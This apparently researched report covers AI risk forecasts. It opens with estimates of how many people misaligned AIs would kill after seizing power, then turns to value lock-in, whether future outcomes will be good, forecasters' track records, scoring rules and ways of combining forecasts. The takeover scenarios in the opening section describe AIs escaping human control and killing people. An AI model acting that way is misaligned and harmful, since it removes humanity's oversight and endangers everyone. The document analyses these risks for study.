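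An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die on average. He gives a 25% chance that every human would die within 300 years as a result.

| Cause | People killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
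| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 30% on average | 15% |
| AI that actively wants to kill people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% on average | 5% |

Industrial expansion could kill people as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans or using the Earth for materials. Greenblatt notes that if an AI had access to the resources of space, sparing humans would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and forfeit less than a billionth of what it could eventually obtain. Even a very slight concern for people might therefore be enough. He gives an 85% chance that AI would have a motive to spare humans, either because it cared a little about them or because others, such as alien civilisations, would reward it for doing so. It could still fail to act on that motive if it was impatient or competing with other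 AIs.

An AI's slight concern for people would not protect them during a takeover, when killing them might improve its chances of success. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is relatively weak, because human resistance would be a greater threat to it.

Others think survival is much less likely. A commenter on the post gave at most a 10–15% chance that AI would care about humans even slightly, partly because developers who had managed to instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. Another estimate is that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, since a misaligned AI might not weigh costs and benefits so carefully. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* was closer to Greenblatt, putting the chance of billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. Christiano's 2023 estimates are similar, with most people dying in half of his takeover scenarios.

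Shlegeris mostly agrees with Greenblatt's figures. Combining them with his own 35% chance of a takeover within ten years gives about a 9% chance of one that leads to human extinction. The 35% is more relevant for judging whether the outcome is good. Greenblatt expects the long-term future to be much worse after a takeover even if everyone survives, and Carlsmith takes nearly the same view, giving the catastrophe premise 95%. The superforecasters give it 40%, which allows for a greater chance that a future humans did not choose and no longer control would still be worth having.

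## How likely a good outcome is if AI does not take over

Even if AI never takes over, people could use it badly. A dozen people could use obedient AI to seize power, or whole societies could settle on a way of life that wastes most of what the technology makes possible. The chance of avoiding takeover is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a good outcome. How much lower that probability is depends heavily on what counts as good.

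### How a future under human control could go wrong

Dictatorships have usually ended because rulers died, made mistakes or lost to rivals. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how advanced AI could remove these limits. A ruler could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of every military and police robot, and store copies in several places. As the AI learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check that the newer version still had the same goals. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such institutions could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A government that can secure itself for ten years may use that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and then another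 40.

Poor values could also become permanent without a dictator. People may one day choose the values of the AIs and children they create, or fix their own beliefs so firmly that no evidence can change them. If moral progress depends on new generations disagreeing with their elders, these choices could end it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes another route, in which competition makes the "fittest" values the most common.

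War and engineered pandemics could cause human extinction, or kill billions and leave the survivors less democratic and less willing to cooperate. Even a free and peaceful society could reason badly as a group, for instance if AI produced false ideologies so persuasive that few people ever gave them up.

### Multiplying four probabilities

In Forethought's January 2026 research note, MacAskill and Mia Taylor turned these dangers into a rough estimate. Each gave four probabilities, assuming that AI does not take over and that everything in the earlier rows of the table has gone well. The figures are for a world in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2035.

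| What has to go well | Taylor | MacAskill | Taylor's figure divided by MacAskill's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all resources | 80% | 86.5% | 0.92 |
| No other catastrophe kills everyone or does lasting damage to civilisation | 96% | 97% | 0.99 |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 65% | 19.5% | 3.3 |
| People reflect well and find ways to combine their different values | 55% | 41.6% | 1.3 |
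| Product | 27% | 6.8% | 4.0 |

"Good enough" values are ones that would develop into the best values after enough careful reflection.

Taylor bases the figure in the first row on the risk of extreme concentration of power. Taylor gives China a 30% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all other countries, and about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. For the United States the figures are 55% and 10%. The total risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.1, or 20.5%, which leaves about 80%. Taylor's other three figures, which the note calls "illegible guesses", have no such calculation behind them.

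Nearly all of the fourfold gap comes from the third row. If Taylor used MacAskill's 19.5% there, the product would fall from 27% to 8%. MacAskill is slightly more optimistic than Taylor about coups and other catastrophes, but gives a lower figure in the third row for two reasons. The first is that MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing) have good enough values. The second is that a group too large to count as extreme concentration could still be very small, and the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them have the right values. The second reason is partly a forecast, but the first is a judgement about ethics that evidence about AI would not settle.

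Both products could be too high because the note sets a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once the other four conditions hold, to 1 for simplicity. Any value below 1 would lower both products. The products could also be too low. A society that has prevented coups and wars is probably unusually competent, and so more likely to reflect well. Taylor tried to allow for this in the fourth row, but it is easy to allow too little, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

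For full automation by the end of 2027, the products are 21% and 4.4%. The figures for arrival before 2035 should lie between these and the ones in the table. For 2045, the note gives Taylor's product as 14%, but the factors (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to 15.7%. With that correction, Taylor's estimates make the future worth about 75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, rather than the note's 93%. Neither comparison is firm, since Forethought says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the dates differently.

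### One forecast, several standards

The four factors assume that AI does not take over, so the probability of a near-best future is

P(near-best) = P(no takeover) × P(near-best | no takeover)

The table shows the probability of a good outcome under three standards, using the 2035 estimates and an invented 75% chance of no takeover.

| What counts as good | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not take over | 75% | 75% |
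| In addition, no tiny group seizes power and no other catastrophe occurs | 58% | 63% |
| A near-best future | 20% | 5% |

Someone who accepts all of MacAskill's estimates could therefore report the probability of a good outcome as 75%, 63% or 5%. Halving the risk of takeover from 25% to 12.5% adds 12.5 percentage points to the first figure but less than one point to the last.

The modest standard used so far, the absence of existential catastrophe, is ambiguous because existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If the best futures are vastly better than pleasant ones, a peaceful, prosperous world that never improves has lost most of its potential and counts as a catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) avoids this by reserving the term for futures worth almost nothing, meaning their value differs from zero by no more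 than 0.1% of the best feasible value. Under that definition, a future worth 1% of the best feasible value counts as survival.

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one if humanity survives. The 10% is an average value, not a probability. It could mean a one in ten chance of the best feasible future and otherwise a future of no value, or the certainty of a future a tenth as good. The research note can equate the average with a probability only because it assumes that nearly all the expected value comes from near-best futures.

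### Why near-best futures may be rare

The argument for this assumption comes from *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by MacAskill and colleagues. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

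This measure can conflict with intuition. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, they admit that their intuition strongly favours having this utopia for certain over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

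MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that societies often commit enormous wrongs that most of their members accept. Slavery is the usual historical example, and factory farming may be a present one. A rich future society could make comparable mistakes about whether digital minds have rights, how many people there should be, or what makes a life go well. They suggest that such factors may multiply, so that a very low score on one removes most of the future's value. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of the best possible one. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 3.4%, and about one in a thousand is worth 48% or more.

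Much depends on whether we multiply the factors. A future that scores 80% on all five is worth 33% if we multiply them but 80% if we average them. Multiplication makes sense for a factor like consciousness, if billions of lives have no value without it. It makes less sense for beauty and equality, since a world with little of one could still have most of what matters. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a different objection, that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never represent a future worse than extinction. If humanity might spread suffering through space, the average value across possible futures could be lower still.

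They also argue that if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a utopia that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because humanity could reach roughly 20 billion galaxies. Even if people used all of those galaxies, they would achieve most of the possible value only by using most of them in something close to the best way.

A moral view can avoid this by putting a ceiling on how much good counts. But it may also put a floor under how much bad counts, and add the two totals. In that case, if one happy star system gets halfway to the ceiling, one miserable star system gets halfway to the floor. A civilisation with 10²² happy star systems and a single miserable one would then be worth no more than half the maximum. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, near-best futures become much easier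 to reach. But if millions of galaxies of happiness exactly balanced millions of galaxies of misery, adding one happy star system could then turn a worthless future into an excellent one.

These arguments show that many consistent ways of valuing the future are hard to satisfy, but they don't require anyone to reject a strong preference for the certain utopia, because that preference is also evidence about what people value.

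### Ordinary standards

Most people would call the common-sense utopia good, whatever fraction of the maximum it achieves. Moorhouse makes a related point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, that a future worth one part in 100,000 of the best could still be far better than the world today. So a 5% chance of a near-best future does not mean a 95% chance of a bad one. For someone with ordinary standards, the 58% and 63% in the table above are probably closer to the chance of a good outcome, although they include some mediocre or unjust worlds.

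People who are unsure which moral view is right could average the values that a future has on each view. Forethought's example gives equal weight to three views. On two of them, the common-sense utopia has 80% of the best future's value, and on the third it has 0.01%. The average is 53%, so the utopia is slightly better than a coin toss between the best future and extinction. But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that under the more plausible methods of comparing views, this difference is more important on the third view, which would reduce the average.

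### Convergence and compromise

A good outcome may be likely even if few possible futures are good, because people can aim for those futures. Few arrangements of metal can fly, yet people build aeroplanes because they aim for those arrangements. With AI advisers to correct errors and point out forgotten considerations, people might come to agree on what is best and pursue it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives reasons to doubt that people's values will converge. People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement will want very different things. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care to act on them. If there are none, people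 who start with different values have no obvious reason to end up agreeing. Wealth doesn't reliably make people altruistic either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of the income their fortunes could earn.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. Groups with different values can often expect more from a deal than from a winner-take-all fight, as Tomasik argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a small minority wanted as many happy beings as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. In the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. Considerations like these helped persuade MacAskill to raise that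 estimate to around 10%, though it later fell slightly to 5–10%.

Compromise works less well between groups that all want as much space as possible, because any space one group gains is lost to the others. It could also encourage threats. A group that cares little about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a group that cares a lot about them gives up resources, and carrying out even a few such threats might destroy much of the future's value. Compromise also requires someone with the right values to have something to bargain with, which is less likely if only a few people hold most of the power.

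The last row of the four-factor estimate already accounts for failures of compromise, so raising it because trade looks promising would risk double-counting. But trade could justify a higher figure in the third row if a small minority with good values is enough. Replacing MacAskill's 19.5% with Taylor's 65% raises the chance of a near-best future if AI does not take over from 6.8% to 23%. With a 75% chance of no takeover, the overall probability rises from 5% to 17%.

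## How past forecasts have fared, and what can be calibrated

It is too early to check any estimate of when transformative AI will arrive or how well things will turn out. But many of the same people and methods have also produced shorter-term forecasts, some of which can now be checked. Forecasters have usually, though not always, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. So far, the most accurate short-term forecasters have not agreed on the long-run risk.

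### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts in one of two ways. Let f be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

Brier score = (f − x)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happened, or −ln(1 − f) if it did not

Lower scores are better. The table compares a forecaster who said 5% with one who said 20%.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
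|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects an average Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 if they report 20%, and about 0.18 if they report 5%.

If one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 20%, a single outcome is weak evidence about which of them was right. If the event doesn't happen, the 5% forecaster scores better, but an event with a 20% chance also fails to happen four times out of five. The odds that 5% was the right figure therefore rise only by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the event does happen, the odds in favour of 20% rise fourfold, which is stronger evidence but far from conclusive. We would typically need 20 to 30 similar,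 independent events to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the right figure.

With that many events, researchers can also measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event happens about 20% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who gives every country the average chance of building nuclear weapons can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which countries will build them.

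### Track records on AI

One of the largest records of past forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
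| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of these four results at least twice the probability the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But the same improvements in language models probably explain all four results, so the evidence is much weaker. The superforecasters evidently did better on other questions, since the two groups' overall accuracy was about the same.

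In contrast, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the participants were not simply cautious about all new technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule that the current trend will continue.

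Forecasters underestimated AI progress in contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. AI researchers did badly too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that in mid-2022, months before the launch of ChatGPT, they expected AI to be years away from writing a high school history essay.

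A later group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Around the end of 2024, 421 readers of the AI Digest website made forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores about 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
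| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold, but it grew nearly fivefold. They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Three questions are too few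 to judge anyone's skill, but these forecasters found the effects of AI harder to predict than its test scores.

### A scenario that ran too fast

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* contains many precise predictions, so its pace can be compared with that of real events. In August 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

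The exact figure depends on how the group averages the predictions. In early 2026 it put the pace during 2025 at about 65%, using averages for each topic. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, largely because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The August comparison also left out some older predictions, so the rise from 65% may not mean that progress was catching up with the predictions. The group's largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. Its prediction that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026 also seems to have been wrong.

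A pace somewhat below 100% should not have surprised the group. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when work began, but that this median had moved later by publication. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The most likely year can be well before the median, because AI might arrive decades from now but can't arrive in the past.

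Lifland also describes a problem with scoring scenarios. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. The most likely story for any given month leaves it out, yet the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. A scenario made only of the most likely steps is therefore too uneventful. If the writers add a specific surprise to correct this, that surprise will probably not happen.

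### One bad input in biological anchors

The biological anchors model had the opposite problem. A 2025 analysis by John Crox, cited in Astral Codex Ten, compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with data from Epoch AI. Both were roughly right about spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

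Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. After five years at those rates, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 230. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Cotra relied on a study of image classification, a fairly easy task on which researchers had already found most of the big efficiency gains. Frontier AI had far more room for improvement. Her strangest assumptions, such as how much computation evolution did, hardly mattered because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancelled out. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the estimated date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

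The data support the corrected inputs, but not yet the forecast date of 2030. Cotra's range was also too narrow. She gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026. One reason is that the model used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out in advance.

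### Do the errors run in one direction?

Most of these forecasts underestimated what AI would be able to do. The exceptions come mainly from people who expected very fast progress. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and the AI Futures Project later estimated that its early model had put the full automation of coding three to five years too soon. The typical error therefore depends on who is forecasting, so other forecasters' underestimates are a poor reason to move the earliest dates even earlier.

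The long list of underestimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a few causes can explain most of it. Language models improved unexpectedly fast as companies made them larger, and again when companies trained them to reason at length. A forecaster who has already adjusted for this should not adjust again. AI Digest's respondents knew the history, and their medians were almost exact on two of the five benchmarks. A further upward correction would have worsened their SWE-Bench Verified forecast, which was already too high.

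But some developments have continued to come faster than forecast. In November 2026, METR reported a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model.

### From benchmarks to dates and outcomes

People who predict benchmarks well have so far not shared a view about transformative AI, so their track records do little to settle the larger questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

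This is partly because the records are short and many of the tournament's questions had nothing to do with AI. A deeper reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards it.

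The tournament's next questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the odds in favour of the experts' view over the superforecasters' will rise by a factor of nine, and if he hasn't, they will fall by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

Benchmarks are even less useful for judging outcomes, which depend on the goals of AI systems and on how companies, voters and governments respond. The forecasters with the best records on benchmarks did worse on this kind of question. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three, and the AI Futures Project made a similar mistake.

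### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

There is some evidence that experts can forecast certain subjects decades ahead. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Once the 25 years were up, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The averages below are from their reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

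| Country | Declared nuclear power within 25 years? | Specialists' forecast | Generalists' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |

Such forecasts can be scored by how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. Specialists scored 98% on five-year forecasts and 97% on 25-year forecasts, while generalists fell from 93% to 89%. Forecasts about borders were less accurate, falling from 86% to 75% over the same horizons, and specialists did no better on them than generalists.

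The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps when events have fairly regular causes. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build nuclear weapons, but borders change for many local reasons. The arrival of transformative AI is somewhat like nuclear proliferation, since researchers can measure inputs such as chips and spending. However, several countries had built nuclear weapons before 1988, so specialists knew what it took, while nobody knows what transformative AI will take. Whether the outcome is good seems more like the border questions, because it could go wrong in many different ways.

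The study is also small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose fairly easy questions and that the period was calm.

Their question about nuclear war is the closest to AI catastrophe. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years. Their better score doesn't narrow the range for the next 75 years, because the two groups gave similar forecasts for the whole century, 40% from the specialists and 42% from the others.

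### Very small probabilities

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is between people who say 10% and people who say 0.1%, and small probabilities are especially hard to get right. *What are we weighting for? (2020)* explains part of the reason. If an event has probability p, and we estimate p from its frequency in n observations, the typical error as a share of the true value is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

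When an event's probability is estimated from its frequency in 100 observations, the typical error is 17% of the true probability if that probability is 25%, about 100% of it if it is 1%, and ten times it if it is one in 10,000.

Another problem is that estimates chosen because they are low tend to be too low. *Irrational Exuberance* (2019) gives the example of an investor who buys only bonds with a stated default risk of 0.1%. Some of those bonds will have that label because somebody underestimated their risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all bonds have a true risk of 0.1% and half have a true risk of 1%, and that assessors confuse the two a fifth of the time. The bonds they label 0.1% then have an average risk of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.28%, nearly three times the label. Those they label 1% have an average risk of 0.82%, which is much closer to the label.

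This is a reason to raise very low estimates of AI risk somewhat, but other errors can make such estimates too high. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, point out that people often treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks about it, and then exaggerate it. A commenter there thought people were much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than to make the opposite error, because they so rarely think about anything that unlikely.

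The form of the question also affects the answers. In the survey of college graduates, changing it lowered estimates from percentages to one in millions. An employee of the Institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop would completely change the debate. Nobody seems to have tested the effect on either group.

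### Why catastrophe forecasts resist scoring

Calibrating forecasts requires many similar events, and humanity has never built transformative AI or gone extinct. Researchers can only use forecasters' records on other questions and hope that their skill carries over.

Extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecasts. If organisers can pay forecasters only if humanity survives, the only Brier score that affects pay is f², where f is the forecast probability of extinction. Forecasters then earn the most by answering 0%, whatever they believe, and someone who honestly answers 10% earns less.

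Other outcomes may take decades to become clear. A prosperous world in 2045 could still be on its way to a permanent dictatorship, and we could not establish on any single date that humanity had lost most of its potential. Such claims easily go untested, and Open Philanthropy found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Lifland hoped that a story would make the dangers of AI feel more real to readers than an abstract argument would. If a warning leads to precautions that prevent a disaster, the forecast looks wrong. A prediction that AI is close could make it arrive sooner by attracting investment or encouraging governments to race to build it.

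When a forecast influences the event it predicts, an honest forecaster can score worse than one who exaggerates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that announcing a probability f of disaster leads people to take precautions that reduce the real probability to 30% − f/2. The only accurate announcement is 20%, because 30% − 10% = 20%. Announcing 27.5% instead cuts the real probability to about 16%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and improves the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.149.

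The AI Futures Project avoids part of this difficulty by assuming no deliberate slowdown, but if one happens, its forecast dates can't be scored fairly.

### Partial remedies

Short-term indicators are the most obvious remedy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Earlier tournaments on world politics identified people who consistently forecast better than others. But an indicator can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results, and in the persuasion tournament they often did not.

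Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are easier to test, because some forecasters have given early dates. Suppose one forecaster gives a 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, the top of the AI Futures Project's November range, and a sceptic gives 5%. If such AI arrives before 2028, the odds shift by a factor of 13 towards the first forecaster. If it doesn't, and nobody has slowed development, they shift by a factor of 0.95/0.35, or 2.7, towards the sceptic. By January 2028 we will therefore know more about whose timelines to trust, but not much more about whether the outcome will be good.

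Consistency checks don't require waiting at all. If a risk is f each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A risk of 1% a year therefore compounds to 63% over a century. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, most people whose five-year forecast was at least 10% raised it for longer periods by less than the compounding formula implies. The proliferation specialists, who were also the most accurate on proliferation, came closest to the formula.

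The same check raises a question about the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose medians for a catastrophe under rapid AI progress were 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. That is a risk of about 0.2% a year both before 2030 and for the 20 years after it. In this scenario AI only matches the best humans around 2030, so one would expect the later years to be much more dangerous. Perhaps the experts think better defences will make up for more powerful AI, or they did not compare their answers. The medians of separate questions can also differ from any individual's set of answers. Passing the check would be little evidence of accuracy, since someone who put the risk at zero for every year would also pass.

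Simulations can test forecasters on events whose true probabilities are known, including very unlikely ones. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on simulated worlds and epidemics. When growth was accelerating and could suddenly change course, more capable models made worse forecasts. AI progress may well follow that growth pattern, so we can't assume that a more capable model would answer this report's questions better.

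The last remedy is reciprocal scoring, which rewards teams for predicting each other's forecasts. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to settle on. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions that did have answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

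Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, is promising for ordinary questions, where teams can reasonably expect each other to find the truth. On AI risk, teams may instead converge on the opinion that seems respectable. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked specialists to predict their colleagues' answers about when AI systems with experiences of their own might exist. They expected a median of 42%, but the actual median was 50.5%. The gap could be due to chance, or people may avoid stating short timelines in public. If they do, reciprocal scoring would reward forecasters for repeating an opinion that their colleagues only appear to hold.

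## Forming one estimate from conflicting evidence

In spring 2026, answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied a roughly 13% probability of AGI before 2035. In November, the AI Futures Project gave a probability of up to 65% for AI at least as capable before 2028. Some of this gap disappears when we compare the forecasts on the same terms. Anyone who wants a single estimate then needs a way to combine forecasts that still disagree.

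### What the gap consists of

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel's definition of AGI requires that it be on sale, whereas a company could reach the AI Futures Project's highest milestone in secret. The panel's definition also varies within the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up, which compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional in the main text and with the best human performance in a footnote.

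An easy definition can distort a forecast just as much in the other direction. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question only required good results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In February 2026, forecasters on another Metaculus question, which sets four conditions for AGI, gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Extending a straight line through those two points gives about 55% before 2035.

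The forecasts also differ in their conditions and dates. Unlike the panel's, the November figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel also answered six months before METR's November report came out, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single reason for their new forecasts. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought events were moving more slowly than in their *AI 2027* scenario. By November, they calculated that AI's speedup of its own development was five months ahead of the scenario.

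Who ends up in each group also matters. The AI Futures Project is a handful of people who work on this subject because they expect AI to transform the world, while the panel includes economists and policy specialists who mostly work on other subjects.

But some of the disagreement is real. The panel's median expert expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours, at an 80% success rate, in 2030. The same experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. These medians imply slightly more than one doubling in eight months, then slightly more than one in the next three or four years. On METR's older trend of one doubling every seven months, the rise from 3.4 to eight hours would take less than nine months. Medians of separate questions don't always fit together, but the experts seem to expect a sharp slowdown in technical progress that the modellers don't expect.

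### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities. The main alternative is to convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back. For n forecasts with odds o₁ to oₙ, the geometric mean is

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The mean of forecasts of 30% and 80% is 55%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 57%. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the same methods give 5.5% and 3.2%. The choice of method therefore matters little for most estimates of arrival before 2035, but it can matter a great deal for estimates of catastrophe. For the risk once dangerous AI is possible, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 0.3%, Carlsmith's original premises give 8%, and Shlegeris's estimate may imply 44%. These figures don't describe exactly the same event, but their mean is 17%, while the geometric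 mean of their odds gives less than 6%.

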